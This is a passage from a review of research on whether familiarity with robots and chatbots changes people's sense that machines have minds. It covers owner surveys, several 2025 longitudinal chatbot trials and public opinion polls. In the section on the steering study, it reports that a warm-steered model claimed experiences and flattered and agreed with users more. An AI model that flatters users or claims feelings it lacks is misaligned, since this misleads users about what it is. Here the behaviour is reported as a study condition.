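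Aoki and Kimura's survey results suggest that a question about a "heart or soul" may not measure belief in a human-like mind. Fifteen of the 39 RoBoHoN owners said that their robot was alive or had a heart, and eleven said that it did not. Aoki and Kimura also asked 12 owners of sex dolls, and seven said that the doll had a heart or soul. The two results are not comparable, partly because the doll owners were recruited through a representative of a company that holds memorial services for such dolls. But an ordinary doll, unlike a RoBoHoN, doesn't talk, dance or recognise its owner, so the doll owners' answers can't have depended on intelligent behaviour. They also may not have meant that the doll could suffer. Bhatti and Robert likewise warn against confusing anthropomorphism with animism, which they describe as a culture of attributing souls to nonhuman things.

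Scholars disagree about how much animism explains. Aoki and Kimura find their RoBoHoN results unsurprising given Japan's cultural relationship to robots, but they surveyed no owners in other countries, so they cannot show that culture explains the results. White and Katsuno do not think an ancient belief in spirits is enough to explain why people sense life in an Aibo, and American soldiers, who have no such tradition, have also held funerals for robots. An observer who infers animist belief from a memorial may be repeating the mistake in the second premise, but about spirits instead of minds.

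### Telling the readings apart

The readings lead to different expectations about the owner who calls her robot lonely:

| Reading | "Is it really lonely?" | Costly choices | Moral claims | After learning how the robot works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Literal belief | "Yes" | She pays to spare it loneliness | Neglect wrongs the robot | Her belief weakens |
| Pretence | "No", or "yes" if she is speaking of the character | She pays for the enjoyment of playing | None outside the pretence | She can play on as before |
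| Alief | "No" | She acts on impulse, less so after reflection | She feels guilt that she does not think justified | Her unease remains |
| Illusion | "No, but it looks lonely" | She goes by what she knows | None that rest on the appearance | It still looks lonely |
| Ritual | Perhaps "yes" to a soul and "no" to suffering | She pays for proper care and a farewell | She owes it respect or gratitude | Little changes, since she never doubted that it was a machine |

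Of these tests, costly choices are the easiest to misread, because attachment alone can motivate them. Aoki and Kimura describe Akihiko Kondo, who in 2018 spent two million yen on a wedding ceremony with Hatsune Miku, a virtual singer he had loved for about ten years. He could talk to her through a device that projected her as a hologram, but he acknowledged that she gave only limited, pre-programmed replies and had no mind of her own, though she might have one some day. When the maker ended the service in March 2020, he wept, and he went on living with her in the form of stuffed dolls. Kondo is not a typical user, but his case shows that someone can love a character for years, spend heavily on it and grieve when it stops responding, all without believing that it has a mind.

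The RoBoHoN survey suggests the same about less unusual people. Of the 37 owners who said what the robot meant to them, 27 called it family, a partner or a friend. Only 16 of all the owners said it was alive or had a heart, including one who thought it could be alive without a heart. So at least 11 of the 27 saw the robot as a companion without saying it was alive or had a heart. These owners belonged to a fan group, and they answered only once, so the survey cannot show whether any of them had believed more at the start.

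Direct questions work better if they separate the character from the machine. A researcher could ask the owner what the robot dog is like, and then whether anything in her home is suffering now. Someone who is pretending should answer freely about the dog and say no to the second question. Questions about moral claims need the same care, since an owner may say it is wrong to leave the robot alone and mean only that a good owner doesn't do that. The scarcity of remarks about rights on the Aibo forums is consistent with all four rival readings.

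The effect of an explanation is more informative. Children whom van Straten and colleagues told about a robot's mental limits ascribed fewer human qualities to it. If children's answers normally described only a character in a game, the explanation should have made little difference, just as learning how stage blood works doesn't change whether a character dies in the play. Without the explanation, some of the children would probably have believed part of what they said about the robot. Alternatively, they may have taken the explanation as new information about the character.

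A cleaner test would offer the owner something that only a believer has reason to want. Suppose the manufacturer sold an update that removed any loneliness the robot might feel without changing its behaviour. An owner who believed the robot felt lonely would have a reason to pay for it. An owner who was pretending would not, nor would one who was only uneasy at the robot's whining, since the whining would continue. No one appears to have run such an experiment with long-term owners.

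If the owner's response is an alief or an illusion, her belief can fade while the impression of a mind lasts, because aliefs and illusions don't depend much on what she concludes about the machine. Her attachment can last too, though an illusion alone would not produce it. Attachment can also last if she is pretending or following a custom, but if she was doing so from the start, she had no belief to lose. She might also have begun as a believer and come to pretend over the years, while still telling visitors the same things.

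## Experiments with chatbots over several weeks

Researchers can study chatbot users from their first use more easily than they can Aibo owners. They can give hundreds of people the same chatbot, question them every week, and alter the chatbot's manner to see the effect. Four studies from 2025 followed chatbot users for three to five weeks.

Two earlier studies found opposite trends. Croes and Antheunis (2021) had people chat repeatedly with Mitsuku, a chatbot that, like ELIZA, followed hand-written rules, and found that their social responses to it declined. Skjuve and colleagues (2022) studied users of Replika and found that their relationships with the chatbot developed. Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, cite the Replika study as evidence that such a relationship takes about a week of regular contact to form. The results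 may differ as much because of the chatbots as because of familiarity, since a program with fixed rules soon repeats itself, while Replika's makers designed it as a companion.

### A chatbot with adjustable warmth

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) report the largest of the four studies in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They recruited 2,028 UK adults, matched to the census on age, gender and race, and asked them to talk to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Of these, 1,996 had at least one conversation and 1,820 reached the last session. Another 1,506 people had a single session, and most answered follow-up questions about a month later, without using the chatbot in between.

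Everyone talked to Llama 3.1, a language model from Meta, but in one of five versions that differed in how hard the model tried to form a relationship. A language model converts text into long lists of numbers, called activations, and passes them through a series of layers before it produces each word. Kirk and colleagues trained an extra list of numbers, called a steering vector, on about 16,000 pairs of example replies. In each pair, one reply sought a relationship with the user and the other avoided it. They adjusted the vector until adding it to the activations made the first kind of reply more likely and subtracting it made the second kind more likely. During the conversations, they replaced the activations *h* at one layer with

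*h* + λ*v*,

where *v* is the steering vector and λ sets its strength. Chance assigned each participant a λ of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1.

With λ at 0, the model behaved as usual. Negative settings made it cold and formal, while positive settings made it warm, so that it joked, expressed a personality, simulated emotions, claimed to have experiences and showed interest in the user. When Kirk and colleagues tested 100 other models, the median model released in 2025 was about as warm as Llama with λ at 0.28, so the warm versions were not far from what people were already using.

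Kirk and colleagues steered the model to be friendly rather than simply instructing it to be, because users could have talked an instructed model out of the role. They simulated users who asked a model, partway through a conversation, to act like a close friend or more like a tool. Models given only instructions shifted by about four points on a ten-point scale of warmth, while strongly steered ones shifted by less than a quarter of a point.

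Participants were also randomly assigned to discuss either personal matters or British policy, and to use a chatbot that either did or did not remember earlier conversations. The main comparisons were between the two warm versions and the two cold ones.

### Less appeal, more attachment

After each conversation, participants rated how engaging they found the chatbot on a scale from 0 to 100. The warm versions led by 11 points after the first session but by only 4 after the twentieth. A novelty effect accounts for only part of this drop. Ratings of the warm versions fell by 0.17 points per session, or about 3.2 points over the month, while ratings of the cold versions rose by 0.19 points per session, or about 3.6. Slightly more than half of the drop in the lead therefore occurred because people came to like the cold versions better, as the mere-exposure effect would predict.

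People liked the moderately warm version, with λ at 0.5, better than the warmest one. Participants enjoyed a warm chatbot's company less as the month went on, but they did not come to think it less useful. Warm and cold versions seemed about equally helpful to them, and that comparison did not change significantly over the month.

To measure attachment, Kirk and colleagues asked participants each Friday how much they agreed with the statement "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week". Average agreement rose by 1.92 points a week on a 100-point scale, and rose faster with warmer versions of the chatbot. Averaged over the month, agreement was 6 points higher with the warm versions than with the cold ones. Participants who used a warm chatbot tended to find it less engaging as they grew sadder to leave it.

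The rise in sadness came mainly in the fourth week, when participants reported how they felt about losing the chatbot for good. On the previous three Fridays, they had reported how they felt about a break until Monday. A bond that formed in the first week and never grew could produce the same jump, because people may notice how attached they are only when they face a loss.

Kirk and colleagues also told participants that the servers would shut down, and let them choose between saying goodbye to the chatbot and finishing immediately. The fee was fixed, so staying took time and earned them nothing. Even so, 44% chose to say goodbye, and they had reported much more sadness than the others (an average of 65.6 against 35.9). The odds of saying goodbye were about twice as high as in the single-session study, which implies that roughly 28% did so there. Participants were not randomly assigned to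 the two studies, so some of this difference may have been there from the start.

A goodbye is not always a sign of affection. Many people thank chatbots out of habit, and participants with the coldest version were also more likely to say goodbye. Nearly 16% of those who said goodbye to that version felt worse about the AI afterwards, compared with 2% to 3.5% for the other versions.

It is not unusual for enjoyment to fall while attachment grows, since couples can lose their early excitement as their bond deepens. But Kirk and colleagues point out that the partners in a healthy human relationship also benefit from it. After four weeks, participants who had used a warm version of the chatbot had no better emotional or social health than those who had used a cold one.

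The averages also describe surprisingly few people. Kirk and colleagues fitted one straight line to each participant's liking over the month and another to their sadness at parting, then sorted people by the direction of the two lines:

| Change over four weeks | Share of participants |
|---|---|
| Liking and sadness both rose | 45.2% |
| Liking fell, sadness rose | 23.0% |
| Liking and sadness both fell | 18.1% |
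| Liking rose, sadness fell | 13.8% |

For most people, liking and attachment moved together. Fewer than a quarter grew more attached to a chatbot while liking it less. Warm versions made this pattern somewhat more common, adding about one such person for every 23 who used a warm version instead of a cold one. This way of sorting people is crude because it treats a barely sloping trend line the same as a steep one, and each person's line for sadness is based on at most four answers.

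### The sense of being understood

Each week, participants also rated how connected they felt to the chatbot, how aware it seemed of what they were thinking or feeling, and whether they felt that it really understood them. These questions come close to measuring the felt impression of a mind. Kirk and colleagues combined the three ratings into a score for perceived understanding, which was about 10 points higher with the warm versions. Across all versions, the score fell by an average of 1.70 points a week, or about 5 points between the first Friday and the fourth. It fell faster with the warmer versions.

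Participants became sadder to leave a chatbot as they came to feel less understood by it. This counts against the idea that attachment to a machine grows because people become surer that it has a mind. Feeling understood is an imperfect measure of that belief, though, because a person can feel less connected to a chatbot without changing her view of what it notices. Kirk and colleagues also first measured this feeling after a week of use, so they would have missed any rise in the first few days.

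People who discussed personal matters were more comfortable sharing private thoughts than people who discussed policy, and this difference grew from about 4 points in the first week to 9 in the fourth. Perceived understanding declined even as people grew more comfortable, although under social penetration theory they should also have come to feel closer.

Participants formed a view of their relationship with the chatbot much sooner. On a scale from "more like a tool" to "more like a friend", they rated the warm versions 14.5 points closer to the friend end, although the average participant still saw the chatbot as more like a tool. The ratings did not change significantly after the first week. This roughly matches the timing that Lemaignan and colleagues proposed for robots, where people's responses level off after some days of use.

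### Whether AI seems conscious, and whether it is

At the end of the trial, Kirk and colleagues asked about consciousness in two ways that correspond closely to the felt impression and the considered belief. They asked how conscious or sentient AI assistants seem when the participant interacts with them. They also asked whether AI assistants are "actually conscious or sentient in a fundamental sense", and combined the answers with those to four more specific questions, on whether AI can feel emotions, is aware of its own existence, gets upset at insults and is pleased by thanks. All answers were on a scale from 0 to 100.

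People who had used a warm version of a chatbot for four weeks rated AI 11.0 points higher on seeming conscious than people who had used a cold version. On the combined measure of belief that AI is actually conscious, the difference was 4.9 points. Both differences were statistically significant, but the effect on impressions was more than twice as large as the effect on beliefs. Most participants still thought that AI is not really conscious.

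The two measures were also only loosely related. The rating for seeming conscious correlated at about 0.3 with each of the five belief questions, while the belief questions correlated with one another at between 0.56 and 0.72. Some people must therefore have rated AI fairly high on seeming conscious and low on being conscious, or the reverse, although the correlations cannot show how many. The comparison of machine minds with a stubborn visual illusion requires this separation between how AI seems and what people believe about it.

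Kirk and colleagues measured these beliefs only once, so their results show a difference between groups, not a change over time. If everyone had started at 25 on the combined measure, a 5-point difference could mean that the warm group rose to 30 while the cold group stayed at 25, that the warm group stayed at 25 while the cold group fell to 20, or that the warm group fell to 20 and the cold group to 15. In the last case, familiarity would have weakened belief in both groups, but less among those who used a warm chatbot.

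In the single-session study, the difference on the combined measure was only 0.9 points and not significant. Kirk and colleagues conclude from this that people need repeated conversations before they generalise from one chatbot to AI as a whole. But participants in that study answered the belief questions about a month after their only conversation, whereas those in the longer trial answered them in their last session. A single conversation might have changed people's beliefs for a few days, and the effect of four weeks of conversations might also have worn off a month later. Only a later follow-up of the longer trial could show whether the difference lasts.

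Even if repeated contact caused the difference, familiarity alone may not explain it. The warm versions simulated emotions and claimed to have experiences, so their users heard such claims repeatedly, while users of the cold versions got formal replies. Twenty conversations with a chatbot that denied having feelings might have reduced belief instead. The steering also made the model more likely to flatter and agree with users, which could have made its claims more welcome. The trial is good evidence that a chatbot's manner can change what people believe about AI within a month, but it doesn't show what contact does when the chatbot makes no such claims.

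### Agency and experience over four chats

Hwang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How AI Companionship Develops*, studied people who already had an AI companion, whereas Kirk and colleagues recruited from the general public. They surveyed 303 American users of Replika or Character.ai, a service on which people talk to invented characters. They then invited some of them to chat once a week for four weeks with a plain chatbot called Study Bot, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 with brief instructions to act as a companion, listen to users and keep its replies short. In the first week, 110 people took part.

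After each chat, participants rated Study Bot's agency and experience on seven-point scales. They had already rated their own companions in the same way. The main results are gaps between the two ratings, so a gap of 0.5 means participants rated their own companions half a point higher than Study Bot. The gap can widen if people think less of Study Bot, even if their opinion of their companions has not changed.

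| | Agency: average for Study Bot | Agency: gap from own companion | Experience: average for Study Bot | Experience: gap from own companion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Week 1 | 4.63 | 0.15 | 2.71 | 0.77 |
| Week 2 | 4.32 | 0.55 | 2.67 | 0.88 |
| Week 3 | 4.51 | 0.33 | 2.76 | 0.80 |
| Week 4 | 4.57 | 0.27 | 2.66 | 0.90 |

In the first survey, users' own companions averaged 4.73 for agency and 3.38 for experience. (The gaps come from a statistical model, so they differ slightly from simple subtraction.) After a single chat, participants credited Study Bot with nearly as much agency as their companions. They rated its agency lower the following week, then partly raised it again. They credited it with much less experience than their companions throughout. Even their own companions scored below the middle of the scale for experience, so the average user leaned towards denying that the companion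 could feel.

Hwang and colleagues describe the later weeks as convergence, because most ratings of Study Bot moved towards those of the participants' companions from week three onwards. For agency, the gap narrowed only in comparison with the dip in week two, and in week four it was still wider than in week one. Hwang and colleagues also fitted curves to the gaps and projected that the gaps for most measures would close after two to four more chats. But a U-shaped curve fitted to a dip and a partial recovery will always continue upwards, so the projection adds little to the four measurements.

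Dropout makes the recovery in ratings harder to interpret. The number of participants fell from 110 to 95, 91 and then 84, and those who were less engaged with Study Bot were more likely to leave. Departures cannot easily explain the dip in week two, since losing less enthusiastic people should have raised the average, but they may explain part of the rise that followed. If the 84 people who remained had not changed their ratings since week two, the 11 who left after that week would need to have averaged about 2.4 for agency to produce the rise. That would be a very low average for a group when the overall average was 4.32, so some of the recovery probably came from participants raising their ratings.

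The cause of the dip is uncertain too. The novelty may have worn off after one chat. But the software also changed, because from week two Study Bot received the text of earlier conversations along with each new one. If that made its replies clumsier, participants would have had good reason to think less of it. Their ratings of its intelligence fell from 5.55 to 4.75 in the same week, which fits either explanation.

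Agency ratings seem to follow how well a chatbot performs, and they can drop or recover within days. Experience ratings hardly moved, although they had plenty of room to rise on the scale. By contrast, when Dutch kindergartners had English lessons with a robot, their belief in its pain and sadness fell sharply within three weeks. The adults in Hwang and colleagues' study had already used AI companions, many for more than a month, so they probably came with settled opinions about what chatbots feel. In support of this, how much experience they attributed to their own companions strongly predicted how much they attributed to Study Bot.

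Participants might have credited Study Bot with as much feeling as their own companions if they had talked to it for a year. Or the gap might have nothing to do with time, since Replika and Character.ai give their characters names, personalities and emotional lines that Study Bot lacked. Four chats cannot separate these explanations, but comparing the two kinds of chatbot from the first day, in people who had used neither, would help.

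### Three weeks with Replika

Guingrich and Graziano came closer to that design by asking people to start using a real companion product. They randomly assigned 183 Americans and others recruited online either to chat with Replika about whatever they liked or to play word games such as Wordle, for at least ten minutes a day over 21 days. The analysis includes the 155 who finished, 78 of whom had used Replika.

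On days 7, 14 and 21, participants answered 22 questions about how far the chatbot had experience, agency, consciousness and a general likeness to humans. Guingrich and Graziano averaged the answers into a single anthropomorphism score. Participants had not yet begun their tasks on day 1, so the researchers did not ask these questions then. Without those answers, the trial cannot test for persistence. The researchers compared trends over time in loneliness, social health, the desire for company and the perceived effects on participants' social lives, but not in anthropomorphism.

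On day 1, participants rated how much they wanted someone to talk to, support or company at that moment. The more they wanted these things, the more humanlike they later found Replika, with correlations of 0.34 on day 7, 0.45 on day 14 and 0.38 on day 21. The link was about as strong after three weeks as after one, and with only 78 people, the differences between the three days could easily be chance.

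The steady correlation is consistent with what the three-factor theory predicts for people who want company. These people continued to see more of a human in Replika than other people did. But the correlation doesn't show whether participants as a whole came to see more or less of a human over time. It would have been the same if every participant's score had dropped by two points between day 7 and day 21.

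Loneliness, by contrast, did not predict anthropomorphism (a correlation of 0.03). This does not fit well with earlier experiments that linked loneliness to seeing minds in gadgets. Guingrich and Graziano suggest a reason in their review of past research. Chronically lonely people may come to distrust others and stop seeking contact. On this view, a current desire for company leads someone to see a mind in a machine, and a lonely person may no longer have that desire.

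Using Replika may also have affected how much people wanted company. The chatbot group wanted it more than the word-game group did on day 7 (1.95 against 1.46 on a scale from 1 to 5) and day 14 (1.94 against 1.49). If a companion chatbot increases the desire for company that leads people to anthropomorphize it, using it could sustain their belief in its mind for a while. By day 21, however, the groups no longer differed significantly.

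Unexpectedly, some people in the word-game group also ascribed mental qualities to their games, perhaps because they thought of the game as an opponent. Hardly anyone can have believed on reflection that a crossword is conscious, so some of the agreement on these scales must be loose or playful, and presumably the same is true of answers about Replika. However, the wish for company did not predict how much people anthropomorphized the games, so the scores for Replika did not just reflect a general tendency to choose high numbers.

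### Attachment and perceived empathy over five weeks

In the summer of 2024, Chandra, Hernandez and colleagues asked 89 people to spend at least ten minutes a day talking to ChatGPT, Microsoft Copilot, Google Gemini or a chatbot called Pi about personal or social matters (*Longitudinal Study on Social and Emotional Use of AI Conversational Agent*, 2025). A comparison group of 60 used the internet and AI as they normally would. Everyone completed six surveys over five weeks, the first before the assigned period of use began. Because the researchers had favoured people with some experience of these products, the first survey does not provide a baseline from before any contact with chatbots. Many participants, however, had not used one for emotional support before the study.

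Participants' agreement that they felt attached to the chatbot rose by 61% among the active users and by 28% in the comparison group. Perceived empathy, the extent to which a chatbot seems to understand and respond to feelings, rose by 35% among the active users and by 9% in the comparison group.

These are percentages of the starting score, which makes the increases look larger than they are. On a five-point scale, a one-point rise is a 100% increase from 1 but a 25% increase from 4. In a separate analysis, Chandra and colleagues found that perceived empathy was about half a point higher among active users on the five-point scale. Even with the increase, participants on average disagreed that they felt attached, though 36 of the 89 active users agreed at the end.

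The result for attachment is also less secure than the one for empathy. Chandra and colleagues compared the two groups on 20 measures, so about one should reach statistical significance by chance alone. The difference in attachment was narrowly significant (p = .035), and the true difference could be anywhere from 2 to 64 percentage points. The difference in perceived empathy was much clearer (p < .001). The researchers also asked active users to talk about their troubles and suggested that they try to befriend the chatbot, so some users may have reported the bond they thought the researchers expected.

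Participants did not all mean the same thing by attachment. One, who had told ChatGPT things that close friends did not know, wrote of crying while saying goodbye to it. But of the 45 active users whose attachment rose, 21 denied becoming emotionally attached, citing the chatbot's unnatural style, its limited emotional intelligence and the lack of any shared experience. They may have become attached to a useful habit.

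The measure closest to mind attribution was agreement that the chatbot "behaved and talked like a human". Agreement rose by 23% among active users, which was not significantly more than in the comparison group. The rise was significantly larger than in the comparison group when only ChatGPT users were counted, but there were only 23 of them. People could also agree with the statement without believing that the chatbot had a mind.

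Perceived empathy rose in Chandra and colleagues' study, while Kirk and colleagues' participants felt less understood as the weeks passed. The timing of the first measurement could explain much of the difference. Chandra and colleagues first surveyed participants before their daily emotional conversations began. Of the 59 active users who later saw more empathy and found that the chatbot's emotional intelligence met or exceeded their expectations, 22 had expected little or none. Kirk and colleagues first asked after a week of use, when any surprise at the chatbot's emotional intelligence would already have raised the ratings. If timing does explain the difference, the two results together would resemble the ratings from the children in the Cozmo study, which jumped early and later fell part of the way back.

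This explanation is incomplete, because perceived empathy did not fall significantly among Chandra and colleagues' active users in the later weeks. Those users talked to several commercial chatbots and could choose among many situations in their own lives, while Kirk and colleagues' participants had short, scheduled conversations with a single model. The two studies' questions also differed. A trial that asked about understanding before the first conversation and every few days afterwards would show whether the rise and the decline are parts of a single trend.

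The table gives the main changes in each study and when the researchers first asked about them. "Held" means no clear change in the available measurements.

| Study | Rose | Fell | Held | First asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kirk and colleagues, four weeks | Sadness at parting; appeal of the cold versions | Appeal of the warm versions; perceived understanding | Ratings as tool or friend | After the first session for appeal; after a week for attachment and understanding; only at the end for consciousness |
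| Hwang and colleagues, four weeks | Agency, after week two | Agency, in week two | Experience | After the first chat |
| Guingrich and Graziano, three weeks | Desire for company relative to the word-game group, on days 7 and 14 only | No clear decline in loneliness or gain in social health | Link between wanting company and anthropomorphism | Day 1 for the desire for company; day 7 for anthropomorphism |
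| Chandra and colleagues, five weeks | Attachment and perceived empathy, relative to the comparison group | No clear decline | Human-likeness, relative to the comparison group | Before the assigned use began |

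## Long-term users and public opinion on chatbot minds

The longest of these experiments lasted five weeks, but some people have used ChatGPT since its release in November 2022, nearly four years ago. Most of the evidence about what such people believe comes from surveys, which compare frequent users with occasional ones, or public opinion in different years.

### Frequent users of ChatGPT

In July 2023, the psychologist Clara Colombatto and the neuroscientist Steve Fleming surveyed 300 US residents, whose ages and genders roughly matched those of the population, according to Imprint's *Tool or conscious entity?*. Participants read a short description of ChatGPT, then rated it from 1 (it clearly does not have conscious experiences) to 100 (it clearly does). The average rating was 25.56, and 67% of participants chose a number above 1. People who used such tools more often tended to give higher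 ratings.

Live Science's headline, *Most ChatGPT users think AI models have 'conscious experiences'*, presented this as a finding about users, but Colombatto and Fleming had sampled the general public. It is also unclear what a low rating above 1 means. Live Science described the scale as a measure of confidence, with 100 meaning certainty that ChatGPT is conscious. Colombatto told Imprint that the answers were amounts, ranging from a little consciousness to as much as a human has. Someone who chose 10 may therefore have thought that ChatGPT was probably not conscious, or that it was definitely conscious, but only slightly. The 67% would also include anyone who chose 2 because they did not want to rule out consciousness entirely.

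Colombatto had expected frequent users to give lower ratings, because they might come to see the chatbot as a tool. She told Imprint that the survey could not show whether frequent conversations lead people to think ChatGPT is conscious or whether people who already think so talk to it more. Something else, such as enthusiasm for technology or a wish for company, could also lead people both to use chatbots and to see minds in them. Age could be another such factor. In *Do People Think ChatGPT Is Conscious?*, a survey of 1,736 people in Poland, older participants were slightly more sceptical. If younger people also use chatbots more, use and belief would be correlated even if neither affected the other.

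Only the first explanation implies that familiarity deepens belief. To test it, researchers would have to randomly assign people to use a chatbot or not, and measure their beliefs before and after. The four-week trial of warm and cold chatbots comes closest, but it varied the chatbot's manner rather than whether people used one.

How people feel about the idea of a conscious machine may also affect whether they use a chatbot. When Guingrich and Graziano asked how comfortable people would be if Replika developed real emotions, users averaged 5.46 on a seven-point scale and non-users 3.05. People who found the idea disturbing may have avoided Replika. But using it may also have made people more comfortable with the idea, and the gap could be wider if uncomfortable users had already left.

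In *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025) put the same question to 410 US adults in July and August 2024, a year after the first survey, and found a different link with use. They asked separately how often people used voice assistants such as Siri, chatbots such as ChatGPT, and "social AI" such as Replika and Character.ai. Use of social AI predicted how conscious people thought ChatGPT was, but use of chatbots or voice assistants did not. Each step up an eight-option frequency scale went with a rating 4.5 points higher, a difference of about 31 points between people who had never used social AI and people who used it more than once a day.

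If using ChatGPT made people think it was conscious, its frequent users should have given it higher ratings. Users of social AI may have formed an impression from chatbots that express feelings and extended it to ChatGPT, or they may already have been more inclined to see minds in machines. But Colombatto and colleagues estimated the effects of all three kinds of use together, so if heavy users of Replika also use ChatGPT a lot, they may have attributed to social AI part of a link with chatbot use in general.

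Using a chatbot frequently is also different from knowing how it works. *Who Attributes a Mind to Whom?* (Yan, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2026) cites a study by Mara and colleagues in which people who knew more about AI anthropomorphized a language model less. This finding is consistent with the knowledge factor of the three-factor theory.

### Change across the public

Participants in 2024 attributed less consciousness to ChatGPT than participants in 2023 did. The share who gave a rating above 1 fell from 67% to 57%, and the average rating fell from 25.56 to 21.51. The median rating in 2024 was 6.

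The true difference may be larger than the gap between these averages. In 2024, participants also took a quiz about the populations of countries, with advice they thought came from ChatGPT. About half took the quiz before rating ChatGPT, and they gave somewhat higher ratings than the rest, although the evidence that the quiz affected ratings is weak. Since nobody took a quiz in 2023, the fairest comparison is with the 201 people who rated ChatGPT before the quiz. They averaged 18.71, nearly 7 points below the 2023 average. If ratings varied about as much in 2023 as in 2024, two random samples would seldom differ that much by chance.

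Colombatto and colleagues suspect that the two samples differed. They doubt that use had lowered people's ratings, because frequent users gave higher ratings in 2023 and because, in an earlier experiment, people attributed more mental capacities to ChatGPT after seeing as few as three of its answers. Neither reason is strong. The 2023 link between use and ratings may not have been causal, and it did not reappear for chatbots in 2024. Three answers are only a first encounter, and an early rise could still be followed by a decline, as in the children's ratings of Cozmo.

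Still, two surveys of different people are weak evidence of a trend. As familiarity changed between the surveys, OpenAI also kept changing ChatGPT and people kept reading about AI in the news.

The AIMS (Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience) survey covers an earlier period and suggests the opposite. The Sentience Institute, a research organisation that studies attitudes to nonhuman minds, began the survey in 2021. It found that by 2023 Americans saw significantly more mind in AI, had more moral concern for it and felt more threatened by it than in 2021. The institute questioned 1,169 adults for the main 2023 wave in April and May, about five months after ChatGPT's release.

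Together, the two series would fit a society-wide version of the curve that Lemaignan and colleagues drew for robots, with attribution rising as chatbots arrived and falling as people got used to them. But the rise and the fall come from different questionnaires, one about AI in general and the other about ChatGPT. AI had also become much more capable, which is an obvious explanation for the rise other than novelty.

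*What Do People Think about Sentient AI?* (2024) describes AIMS as a longitudinal study, but each wave surveys different people, so it cannot track individuals. The average could rise because existing users changed their minds, or because people who had never thought about the matter formed an opinion. Pauketat's *2025 End of Year Summary* (2026) reports that the institute ran another wave in 2025, which would extend the comparison into the period when chatbots had become ordinary.

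### "Is conscious" and "could be conscious"

The share of people who believe in AI consciousness depends heavily on how researchers ask. For *Identifying Features that Shape Perceived Consciousness in Large Language Model-based AI* (2025), 123 people used a five-point scale to rate how likely it was that AI could experience subjective consciousness. Eleven chose the lowest option, "completely unlikely". The paper counts the other 112 as thinking that AI could be conscious in some way, including anyone who chose the second-lowest option.

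| Survey | People | What they judged | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colombatto and Fleming, 2023 | 300 in the US | How far ChatGPT has conscious experiences (1–100) | 67% above 1 |
| Colombatto and colleagues, 2024 | 410 in the US | The same | 57% above 1 |
| *Do People Think ChatGPT Is Conscious?* | 1,736 in Poland | ChatGPT's capacity for conscious experience (1–100) | 74% at least minimal |
| *What Do People Think about Sentient AI?* | Adults in the US | Whether any AI is sentient now | About 20% yes |
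| *Identifying Features that Shape Perceived Consciousness in Large Language Model-based AI* | 123 | How likely it is that AI could be conscious (1–5) | 91% above 1 |

When people were asked whether any AI is sentient now, only about one in five said yes. The higher figures mostly reflect people who won't rule out the possibility. Someone who rates ChatGPT at 5 out of 100 counts as attributing some consciousness to it, but would probably answer no if asked whether it is conscious.

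The 2024 survey also provides little evidence that most people think ChatGPT has feelings. Participants rated its capacity for ten states related to intelligence, such as memory, planning and reasoning, at an average of 59.39 out of 100. The average was 12.25 for ten states related to experience, such as fear, hope and pleasure. Ratings of consciousness were related to both sets of ratings, but more strongly to those for experience.

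Beliefs about present and future AI can also change in opposite directions. The Sentience Institute found that people expected sentient AI to arrive sooner in 2023 than they had in 2021. Someone who uses a chatbot every day might notice how fast it improves and conclude that a conscious machine is coming, but also become more familiar with its mistakes and decide that this one is not conscious. If a survey asked her whether AI "could" be conscious, her answer would reflect only the first change. Researchers studying familiarity would do better to ask about a particular system as it is today.

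### Whether a familiar technology loses its social pull

People may also respond socially to a machine without believing anything about its mind. In the early 1990s, the communication researcher Clifford Nass and his colleagues proposed that people automatically apply social rules to computers, a theory they called Computers Are Social Actors. They distinguished this response from anthropomorphism, which they understood as a conscious belief that a machine has human characteristics. They argued that the human brain evolved when only living things behaved socially, so it reacts to a computer's social cues much as it would to a person's. If they are right, a few decades of living with computers should not change this response.

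One of their experiments, published in 1994, tested whether people are polite to computers. A computer taught each participant 20 facts about American culture and gave a 12-question test. It then told the participant that eight answers were correct and praised its own teaching. Half of the participants rated the sessions on the same computer, and half on an identical one in another room, using 21 adjectives such as "helpful" and "friendly". The experiment was based on the idea that people give kinder answers when an interviewer asks about herself than when someone else asks about her. The average rating was 5.6 among the ten participants who answered on the same computer and 4.5 among the ten who answered on the other one.

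For *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, Heyselaar (2023) repeated the experiment in 2022 with 132 people, mostly young adults, at a Dutch university, using the original scripts and an ordinary desktop computer. The average was 5.7 on both computers, with no sign of the difference that Nass and colleagues had reported. She concluded that the theory may hold only for emergent technology, and that people may stop treating chatbots and robots socially within a generation.

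The original participants already used computers daily, and many wrote their own programs, so general experience with computers had not made them less polite. Heyselaar responds that they mostly used computers for e-mail and word processing and were not used to one that behaved socially. Her theory is therefore about familiarity with social machines rather than with computers in general.

The scores do not fit her conclusion neatly. If people had stopped being polite to the computer, one might expect lower scores when they evaluated it on the same computer. Those scores were almost unchanged, at 5.7 compared with 5.6 in the earlier study, while scores given on the other computer rose from 4.5 to 5.7. Scores from two countries almost 30 years apart are not strictly comparable, and the Dutch participants may have been more generous. But the pattern also fits an alternative that Heyselaar mentions,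 that participants assumed the two computers were connected and were polite to both.

It may also be that nothing changed between 1994 and 2022. The original study had ten people in each group, so a large difference could have arisen by luck, and nobody repeated it directly in the intervening years. Heyselaar's larger sample makes an effect of the original size unlikely in this setting today, but it cannot show whether such an effect once existed and then faded.

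Heyselaar argues for the novelty explanation by comparing other studies. Researchers found social responses to a talking navigation system in 2005, to Amazon's voice assistant Alexa, and to a lost robot that asked people for help in 2016. They found none to a text-based chatbot in 2003 or to robots in 2021. But the machines also differed in other ways. For example, the navigation system had a voice and the text chatbot did not. It is also doubtful that chatbots were more familiar to the public in 2003 than navigation systems were in 2005. To test her idea, researchers would need to measure how novel each machine seems to participants, instead of classifying its novelty after they know the result.

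*Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs* gives two reasons to expect that people still respond socially to chatbots. Chatbots are still an emerging technology, and they give richer social cues than a desktop computer. If the response comes from novelty, it should weaken as chatbots become as ordinary as word processors, but if it comes from the cues, it should last as long as chatbots talk like people and might strengthen as they improve.

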